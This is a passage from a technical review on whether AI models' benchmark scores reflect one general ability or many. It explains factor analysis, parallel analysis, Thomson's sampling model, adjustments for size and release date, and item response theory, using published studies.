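Most rules for choosing the number of factors use *eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is the variance that one principal component captures, in units of a single benchmark's variance. In the four-benchmark example, the eigenvalues are 2.83, 0.63, 0.27 and 0.27, which add up to 4.

*Kaiser's rule* keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark contributes. It finds one factor in the example, even though the correlations came from two. Some analysts instead keep adding factors until together they explain a set share of the variance. With a threshold of 85%, they would keep two here, since the eigenvalues 2.83 and 0.63 make up 86.5% of the total.

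*Parallel analysis* allows for the small chance correlations between unrelated columns in a small table, which push some eigenvalues above 1. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95% of the corresponding random ones. *One Capability or Many?* reports a first eigenvalue of 9.53, against a random threshold of 1.79, and a second of 0.91, against 1.57, so the analyst would keep one factor.

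These rules belong to exploratory analysis, in which any benchmark may load on any factor. In *confirmatory factor analysis*, the researcher states beforehand which benchmarks load on which factors, then measures how closely the correlations predicted by that model match the observed ones. Two common measures are the CFI, where 1 is a perfect fit and analysts usually want at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, where 0 is perfect and they usually want at most 0.08. A common structure in this work is the *bifactor* model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some or all tests also load on a narrower factor that does not correlate with it.

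### The first studies: three factors, then one and a half

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 AI models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity, suggested three factors. They named these comprehension (33% of the variance); language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%); and reasoning (17%).

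The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which is not surprising with almost as many tasks as AI models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into much the same three groups. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two AI models, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and the next best scored 1.04. The published scores imply that these two account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in reasoning, so the factor may partly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with them. The evidence that language modelling is separate is stronger. AI models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), which would be odd if both came from a single ability.

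Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 AI models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, commonsense reasoning and factual knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests.

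The researchers had expected four narrower factors beneath a general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but this structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but one-factor and two-factor models both fitted badly. The researchers note that parallel analysis gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed three pairs of very similar tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. The CFI was then 0.984, though the RMSEA of 0.089 still exceeded their limit of 0.08.

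The general factor is convincing here, since every test loads on it at 0.64 or more. The rest of the structure is less certain because Ilić and Gignac chose it after other structures failed to fit the same data, which partly explains its good fit. They got similar results with 1,599 and 2,415 AI models, but these samples overlap with the smaller one.

### Newer studies: from one factor to eight

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 AI models' scores on ten current benchmarks, including hard science questions, competition mathematics, programming and command-line tasks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond. This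 extends the earlier finding to agent tasks, in which an AI model takes actions over many steps. The command-line benchmark loaded at 0.83 and a customer-service one at 0.82, so they were more closely related to the exam-style tests than their content would suggest.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 tasks. They combined Kaiser's rule with the 85% threshold to choose the number of factors. To help name each factor, they used language models to summarise the tasks with the highest loadings. The factors include general language understanding, long documents, specialised knowledge, and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks with the same format loaded on different factors. TriviaQA and GPQA both consist of factual questions, but TriviaQA loaded on long documents, where finding evidence matters most, and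 GPQA on graduate-level reasoning.

The eight factors change little when some AI models or a single task are removed. After a random 30% of the models were removed, every factor reappeared with its axis turned by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task turned the axes by at most 2.4 degrees. However, a stable factor is not necessarily an important skill. No task loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so this factor explains at most 14% of any task's variance. The method also assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, so a general ability, if there is one, may be spread over all eight.

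Maimon and colleagues argue that their eight factors are more useful than principal components. Among 13 AI models, the average of the factor scores correlated at 0.73 with people's preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, compared with 0.28 for the average of the principal component scores. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86, so the comparison does not show that eight factors are needed to predict what people prefer.

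In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual benchmark items rather than total scores. The data covered six benchmarks and over 4,000 submissions to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They used confirmatory factor analysis to compare six factor structures, repeated the analysis on many random samples of items, and also predicted held-out answers. The last column of the table gives the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability of being correct to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

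| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, uncorrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One factor per benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure matches the correlations best but predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it has fitted noise. Hardy and colleagues prefer the simpler bifactor model, which does well on both. But six unrelated benchmark factors predict held-out answers equally well, so the case for a general factor depends on it better explaining the correlations between benchmarks.

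Two further results count against every structure in the table. Some pairs of items stayed associated after the analysts accounted for all the factors, which violates local independence. The flexible structures also still fitted well when the analysts reassigned items to benchmarks at random, so benchmark names capture only part of what the items have in common.

The same study used *generalizability theory*, which divides the variation in scores by its source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation. The contributor who submitted an AI model accounted for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%. Contributors differ in their data and methods, so some apparent differences in ability between individual models are differences between groups of related models. Many submissions are modified copies of a few base models, so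 4,000 submissions contain much less information than 4,000 independent models would.

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. In summer 2026, an informal analysis of newer benchmarks extended it to four scales, using a method related to factor analysis. The scales covered abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. The analysis also included scores from groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale cannot rank both people and models. The four scales predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than one scale did.

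This result is tentative because only 6% of the table's cells contained scores. Repeated runs of the analysis settled on different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. The axis for older tests may also be an artefact of timing, since nobody had run the benchmarks that define it on the newest AI models.

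The other analysis grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly AI models performed on them. One group contained software repair, command-line tasks, web development, office work and, surprisingly, chess puzzles. Another contained a geography game, science questions and competition mathematics. Planning several steps ahead may help with both chess and software repair, but many pairs of benchmarks had only a few AI models in common, so the two could also have been grouped by chance. In a first attempt, the analyst replaced missing scores with averages, and the benchmarks grouped largely by release date. Clustering also can't show how many abilities exist, because it produces groups even when one factor explains nearly all the variation in scores.

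### Why the counts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules. Holm and colleagues applied both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis to five sets of scores.

| Set of scores | AI models × tests | First factor | Factors by Kaiser's rule | Factors by parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own Danish tests | 83 × 8 | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| ScandEval, Danish part | 199 × 8 | 88% | 1 | 2 |
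| ScandEval, all languages | 199 × 24 | 77% | 2 | 2 |
| HELM Lite | 90 × 10 | 78% | 2 | 2 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 × 6 | 97% | 1 | 2 |

The rules disagree on two of the five sets. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, parallel analysis kept a second factor that explained only 3% of the variance. Chance produces very little correlation in a table with 2,859 rows, so parallel analysis can keep even a tiny factor. The same scores could therefore be reported as having "two factors" or "one dominant factor".

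Passing such a test also doesn't settle how many factors are useful. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in a large set of AI responses, while parallel analysis allowed up to three. Its statistical models used three factors, but in some cases using two, or more than three, predicted results better.

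The number of factors also depends on the choice of benchmarks. ScandEval covers eight languages, and going from its Danish tests to the full set lowered the first factor's share from 88% to 77% with the same 199 AI models. Kaiser's rule then gave two factors instead of one. In a study of only ten AI models, Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on their visual pattern puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of standard benchmarks. If such puzzles were common in benchmark collections, a second factor would probably be common too. A factor can only appear if several tests in the collection depend on it, which is why Burnell and colleagues caution that their three factors might change with other tasks. The choice of benchmarks may also help explain why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports five factors from parallel analysis of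 a different collection.

The number of factors also depends, less obviously, on the range of AI models tested. In the example of the four mathematics and reading benchmarks, suppose the analyst drops the weakest and strongest AI models, so that general ability varies half as much while everything else stays the same. The correlation between a mathematics and a reading benchmark falls from 0.55 to 0.13, while the correlation within a subject falls only from 0.73 to 0.48. The second eigenvalue rises from 0.63 to 1.21, so Kaiser's rule now finds two factors, even though no AI model's abilities have changed. The AI models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from about 100 million to 238 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). A range that wide makes one large factor more likely, and a study of five rival frontier models might not find one.

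### What totals hide

Most of these studies use benchmark totals, which average over hundreds or thousands of items. Averaging removes noise, but it can also make loosely related items look like one strong ability. Suppose every item has a pass rate of 50%, and any two items correlate at only 0.05, whether or not they come from the same benchmark. An AI model that passes one item then has a 52.5% chance of passing another, against 47.5% for an AI model that fails it. If two benchmarks have n such items each, their totals correlate at

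0.05n / (1 + 0.05(n − 1)),

which is 0.84 for 100 items and 0.96 for 500. The small shared part adds up over the items while the rest cancels out. Ilić and Gignac's results are consistent with this effect. The average correlation among their six shortest tests, with at most 52 items each, was 0.63 instead of 0.73, though the shorter tests also had different content.

A general factor can therefore explain 75% of the variance in benchmark totals even when single answers barely predict one another. It is good evidence that scores on whole benchmarks vary together across AI models, but not that any one model answers consistently. A model with a high score on a mathematics factor may have mastered fractions completely, or it may get a few items right in every topic.

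Maimon and colleagues tested 20 held-out AI models on 12 of their 44 tasks and used the results to estimate the models' scores on all 44, with a mean squared error of 0.095 on standardised scores. A developer could use estimates like these to skip some benchmarks when testing a new AI model that resembles earlier ones. But a user who wants to know whether the model will answer a particular fraction problem correctly needs evidence from individual items.

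## What the general factor does and does not show

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general intelligence, which he called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes two meanings g has since acquired. Psychometric g is a summary of test scores, such as their first principal component. Psychological g is a capacity inside the person that causes the scores. Even critics of g mostly accept the summary, but they dispute whether such a capacity causes the scores.

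AI benchmark scores show a *positive manifold*, meaning that scores on all tests in a set correlate positively, and a large general factor accounts for most of this pattern. One underlying ability would explain it, but so would several other arrangements, some of which contain nothing general.

### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed one such arrangement in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Any two tests then share some elements, and a person who is strong in those elements does well on both. For an AI model, an element might be a fact, a grammatical construction or a step in long division.

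Suppose there are ten elements, a mathematics test draws on elements 1 to 7, and a French test draws on elements 3 to 9. The tests share five of their seven elements. If the elements vary independently and equally across AI models, and each score is the sum of its elements, the two scores correlate at 5/7, or about 0.71.

With a large number N of elements, each with a variance of 1, let every test draw at random on a share p of them. The variance of a test score is pN, because the variances of independent elements add up. The chance that two tests both draw on a given element is p × p, so their expected covariance is p²N. The expected correlation is therefore

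p²N / pN = p.

If each of 12 tests draws on 70% of the elements, the expected correlation between any two is 0.7. The first principal component then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.7 = 8.7 and explains 8.7 / 12 = 72.5% of the variance, while each of the other eleven explains 2.5%. A one-factor model with a loading of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 on every test would fit these correlations perfectly. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had a similar average correlation of 0.73.

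The general factor in this example measures an AI model's total across all N elements, since each test correlates with that total at 0.84, the same as its loading on the factor. An evaluator could use the factor to predict a model's score on a thirteenth test that samples the elements in the same way. But no part of the model corresponds to the factor, just as no part of a library corresponds to its number of books.

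The calculation assumes that elements are independent, vary equally and have additive effects on scores, and that tests sample them without regard to content. It also assumes that there are enough elements for the actual overlaps to stay close to the expected ones, and that luck does not affect scores. Luck would lower the correlations. Tests with similar content would share more elements than average, which would produce narrower factors alongside the general one. The result depends most on the share of elements each test draws on. If that share were only 10%, the expected correlation would be 0.1 and the first component would explain 17.5% of the variance. Thomson's explanation therefore works only if benchmarks that look different rely on mostly the same elements. This is plausible for the elements used in understanding a question or following instructions, but less so for specialised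 facts.

Another possibility is *mutualism*, in which abilities that start out separate help one another grow. Krakauer traces the idea to van der Maas and colleagues. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Suppose an AI model's mathematics M and reading R have independent starting values a and b, and each ends up at its own starting value plus 0.4 times the final level of the other:

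M = a + 0.4R and R = b + 0.4M.

Solving these gives M = (a + 0.4b) / 0.84 and R = (b + 0.4a) / 0.84. M and R each depend on both starting values, and if a and b vary equally across AI models, M and R correlate at 2 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69. Training in mathematics would improve reading here, even though no third ability underlies the two.

### Removing the effects of size and release date

AI models' scores also have common causes that people's scores lack. Larger networks do better at nearly everything, later releases usually benefit from more data and better methods, and developers try to raise many scores at once. Shared training data, which researchers often add to this list, can produce correlations only if models differ in how much of it they were trained on or absorbed. Otherwise it can't explain why some models score higher than others.

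An analyst can test whether a common cause, such as model size or release date, explains the correlations between benchmarks. For each benchmark, she predicts every AI model's score from its size or release date, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and correlates the remainders across benchmarks. The result shows whether a model that beats others of its size or age on one benchmark also tends to beat them on the rest.

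*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusts for model size, using difficult language and reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. According to *One Capability or Many?*, the adjustment lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis argues that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size, and it proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than statistical models built on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to size. But "proxy" overstates the result, since three-quarters of the average correlation remained after the adjustment. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated with the number of parameters at about 0.6, so size accounted for only about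 36% of its variance.

Developers mostly keep the sizes of frontier AI models secret, so *One Capability or Many?* adjusts for release date instead of size. Its main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each an AI model at one reasoning setting. Release date explained about half the variance in the first of three factors. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When the analysis used one row for each AI model instead of one for each setting, the share started higher, at 90.2%, and dropped by 24.1 points.

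Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 AI models with scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A straight-line trend over time explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71.

| Study | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
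|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Release date | First factor, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component, share of all variance | 90% | 77% |

In all three studies, model size or release date explains part of the general factor, but most of it remains after adjusting for them. The remainder is hard to interpret. If larger models score higher because they have more of some general ability, adjusting for size also removes differences in that ability. Adjusting for size or date also removes too little, because two models of the same size can differ in the quality of their training data, and two released in the same month can come from developers with very different budgets.

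### Whether paid work needs a separate ability

Developers increasingly use *economic benchmarks*, which imitate paid work. If success at such work depended on an ability that academic tests miss, the economic benchmarks should form their own factor. *One Capability or Many?* includes four, covering professional assignments, command-line tasks and customer service. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had none of their own. They separated from the others only when the study extracted three factors, and no rule for choosing the number of factors gave three.

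The same study then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors lowered the mean squared error on standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a gain that is small but unlikely to be chance. A second linear method also favoured the three factors. Random forests and gradient boosting, which make predictions with many decision trees, did better with the average, but their errors were larger overall, which is a reason to give the linear results more weight.

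Under ridge regression, the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The scores therefore contain some structure that a single average misses, but that structure has no special connection with paid work. Part of the gain might occur even if every score reflected a single ability, because a regression on three factors can give more weight to the more informative benchmarks, whereas a plain average counts all eleven equally.

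### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that AI models had a strong general factor while developers were all improving them the same way, with larger networks and more text, and that this factor weakened as developers began to specialise. He grouped the models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of his benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those released in the following six months, and 64% for those released after that.

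The last figure, 64%, comes from only four AI models. With four benchmarks and four models, unrelated scores would on average give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance, so 64% is almost no evidence of how strong the general factor is. Krakauer treats this period as only descriptive.

The earlier fall is based on eight AI models in one period and seven in the next. Across all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to real divergence between AI models, arguing that each period is too short for a general upward trend to matter much. However, the earlier period lasted over a year and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his 19 AI models. The first component could be smaller in the later period simply because those AI models were closer together in overall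 ability. There is also little sign of a continuing decline in later data. In the July 2026 scores used in *One Capability or Many?*, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks.

Krakauer also argues that AI models specialise beneath the general factor, gaining in one area at the expense of another, but the correlations he cites are not evidence of this. After he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and they averaged −0.24. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the first component, so subtracting it amounts to measuring each AI model against its own average. An AI model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another, and with five equally variable benchmarks the correlations must average −0.25, which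 is close to the −0.24 he found.

The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59 after the subtraction, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, which suggests two narrower groups. But the correlation between mathematics and science was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 when Krakauer analysed the two periods separately.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

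Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, imagines two worlds that could explain the general factor in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, AI models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

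The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI models had one general ability or were trained separately on each subject, because the scores measure what a model can do and not how it came to do it. Suppose a new model scores higher than its predecessor in both chemistry and French. Its general ability may have improved, or its developer may have bought training data for both subjects. Comparing models released in the same month doesn't settle which explanation is right, because their developers' budgets still differ.

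Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis of benchmarks from 2023 onwards and looked for differences between AI models in the smaller components. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at visual tasks and the hardest research-level mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title of the analysis includes the word "Claudiness".

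Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had focused on models that write software as agents, and its success there did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, Epoch filled in missing scores from the most similar cases in the data. Versions of Claude tend to resemble one another, so this step may have made differences between companies look larger than they are.

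But a similar pattern has since appeared in newer AI models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but trailed Claude by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. If one ability determined every score, two models could swap ranks between subjects only through measurement error. The margins are small enough for error to have contributed, but this result and the earlier one together make the extreme form of the deep world unlikely.

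### Equal index scores and unequal work

Epoch has also tested AI models on its own office tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The index was a good guide to these results, since the two models were only two points apart on it.

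By November 2026 two newer AI models shared the top of the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. Epoch tested both models and four others on its work tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

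AI models that tie on the index can also differ on other tests of professional work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Claude's covers 113. According to thezvi, Astra was also substantially ahead on GDPx, another benchmark of work tasks, with its gains concentrated in science-heavy fields.

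Such gaps are compatible with a strong general factor. If index scores correlate at 0.9 with work-task scores across AI models, the index explains 81% of the variance in work scores. Among models with the same index score, work scores still have a standard deviation of √0.19 ≈ 0.44 times the overall standard deviation. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 0.44 × √2 ≈ 0.62 times the overall one. If that overall standard deviation were 20 points, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and a gap of 5.5 points would be unremarkable.

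These results therefore limit what a buyer can infer from the index more than they help to choose between the deep and contingent worlds. They also don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has more of a single "work ability" that the index misses, since strength in science would explain its lead on GDPx just as well. The mix of tasks matters too, since Hong and colleagues found in October that AI models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

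### What would favour a shared ability

The case for a real shared ability is still serious. Correlations between benchmarks stay positive and fairly large after controlling for model size or release date. Controlling for size is a harsh test if larger models score higher because they have more of the shared ability. A plain average of the other benchmarks also predicted most of the variation in scores on customer service, command-line and professional tasks, which have little in common on the surface. If every ability were separate and developers paid to improve each one, differences in their priorities should have weakened these predictions more, unless developers' budgets vary far more than their priorities.

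Supporters of g also point out that, in research on people, general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. This is not decisive, because the totals of two separate sets of 12 tests in Thomson's example would correlate at about 0.97. They would do so because each total is close to a count of the same elements.

Epoch suggests testing AI models on an unusual benchmark that developers could not have prepared them for. If models of similar size and age ranked in the order that the general factor predicts, the contingent world would be hard to defend, because no developer would have paid for that particular skill. Results from one candidate benchmark favour the contingent world. Haznitrama and colleagues found almost no correlation between scores on their visual pattern puzzles and on standard benchmarks, though they tested only ten models. The test is also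 hard to set up properly. Outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual, and benchmarks on which leading models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

Even a good result would not rule out Thomson's explanation, because the unusual benchmark might draw on many of the same elements as the familiar ones. To distinguish a single ability from overlapping elements, researchers have to run training experiments, which change an AI model and show which scores move. If a single ability is responsible, training that raises it should raise each benchmark score in proportion to that benchmark's loading on the general factor. A benchmark with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much, in standardised units, as one with a loading of 0.4, whether the model was trained on chess or chemistry. If elements are responsible, the two kinds of training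 should raise scores on different benchmarks.

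## Item response models: evidence from single questions

Training experiments are expensive, and outsiders can't run them on AI models whose developers keep the weights private. Records of answers to individual questions are cheaper to collect and contain much information that a benchmark total leaves out. An analyst can use them to estimate each AI model's ability, predict every answer from that estimate, and look for patterns in the prediction errors. If the items have only one ability in common, the errors should look random.

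### From ability to the chance of a correct answer

In item response theory (IRT), the Rasch model is also called the one-parameter logistic model. For AI model i with ability θᵢ and item j with difficulty bⱼ, its formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* aⱼ, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

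P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

If an item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, the product aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) for an AI model with ability 1 is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. For an AI model with ability 0, it is 27%. If the discrimination were 0.5, the two chances would be 56% and 44%, and a correct answer would be weak evidence of high ability. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing. With four answer options and a floor of 25%, the 73% becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 80%.

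The one-parameter formula gives two AI models the same ability if they pass the same number of items on a test, whichever items those are. The two-parameter formula weights each pass by the item's discrimination. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the three-parameter formula to WinoGrande, a commonsense test, and describes two AI models that each answered 83.3% of the items correctly but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder, more discriminating items and the other on the easier ones. Jo and Wilson point out that switching from accuracy to IRT means adopting a different theory of capability, and that readers can easily miss the change.

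The formula extends to several abilities. With two, it becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + dⱼ))),

where dⱼ is higher for easier items. If both discriminations are 1 and d is −1, an AI model with abilities 2 and −1 has a 50% chance of success, and so does one with 0.5 and 0.5. Strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such abilities compensatory and gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. The formula suits an item that needs both of two skills less well, because no amount of algebra makes up for being unable to read the question.

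### Looking for what ability leaves unexplained

Two items are locally independent if ability accounts for everything they share. Suppose 100 AI models have the same ability, and each has a 50% chance of passing item A and a 50% chance of passing item B. If the answers are independent, about 25 models would pass both items and about 25 would fail both. If 40 pass both and 40 fail both, the items have a correlation of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6 that ability does not explain.

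In real data abilities differ, so the analyst subtracts the predicted probability of a pass from each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and correlates the remainders. A large remaining correlation may mean that both items need the same narrower skill, or that one item is a near copy of the other, so an AI model that memorised one has the answer to both. Either can produce the same correlation, so someone has to read the items to find out which it is.

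A benchmark with 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs of items, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 25,000 pairs even if ability explained all the correlation between items. Small samples add a bias, because the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties from the same answers she then checks. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses samples of 48, accounts for this by simulating data that satisfy local independence and flagging only pairs whose leftover correlation exceeds 95% of the simulated correlations. Hardy and colleagues found leftover associations in data from thousands of Open LLM Leaderboard submissions, so small-sample bias is a less likely explanation for their result.

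### A hard question is not an isolated ability

These formulas give each item a difficulty that is the same for all AI models, so items can differ in difficulty without each measuring a separate ability. An item can also be hard for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a wrong answer key. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, matched 5,984 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to a published check for errors. The 374 items with errors had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest.

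The isolated-item view makes a different claim, which needs an extra term:

aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + δᵢⱼ.

The term δᵢⱼ is specific to one AI model and one item. It is positive if the model does better on the item than its ability and the item's difficulty predict. The isolated-item view predicts many large values of δ that recur when the model is asked the same question again but don't carry over to related items. A narrow skill would also produce recurring values of δ, but they would rise and fall together across all the items that need the skill.

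An analyst can't separate δ from luck if each AI model answers a question only once. Suppose IRT predicts that each model in an equally able group has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each model may succeed half the time, or half the models may always succeed and the other half never. In both cases, about half the models would be correct on a single try, so the analyst has to ask them the question again to tell the cases apart.

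In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight safety benchmarks and found 41 pairs of AI models that a 40-item ability test could not tell apart on any of them. The models in each pair still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. The team then collected new answers to 500 items from 16 online services and matched each service to the AI model whose earlier answers agreed most with the new ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct AI models.

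Answers therefore contain a stable pattern that overall ability does not explain, as the isolated-item view predicts. The evidence that items are isolated is weaker, because AI models with different mixes of narrow skills would be just as recognisable, and some of the 14 models also differed in overall ability. The team also set the randomness of the replies to zero, so a repeated answer may be little more than the same calculation run twice. Even so, AI models disagreed with their own earlier results on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another, where the scoring method was sensitive to small changes in wording.

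### MMLU: almost one ability, with family quirks

Paquin and Jain's main analysis covers 1,000 AI models with public weights and all 14,042 MMLU items. They compared two statistical models, one with a single ability and a confirmatory one with two abilities. In the two-ability model, science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) items depend only on the first ability, and all other items depend only on the second. MMLU's designers had already divided the items this way, so Paquin and Jain could not adjust the division to fit the answers.

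Ability in STEM and ability in other subjects correlated at 0.965. A simpler check, which compared equally long sets of STEM and other items and corrected for unreliability, gave 0.977. Paquin and Jain also hid 5% of the answers during fitting and predicted them afterwards. Using two abilities predicted the hidden answers reliably better than using one (z = 8.2), but the log-likelihood rose by only 243.6 over 703,696 answers, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to a typical answer from 60% to 60.02%. The two abilities are statistically distinguishable, but one number would be enough for most AI models. Qwen2-72B was one of the exceptions, with a STEM ability 0.88 standard deviations above its ability in other subjects.

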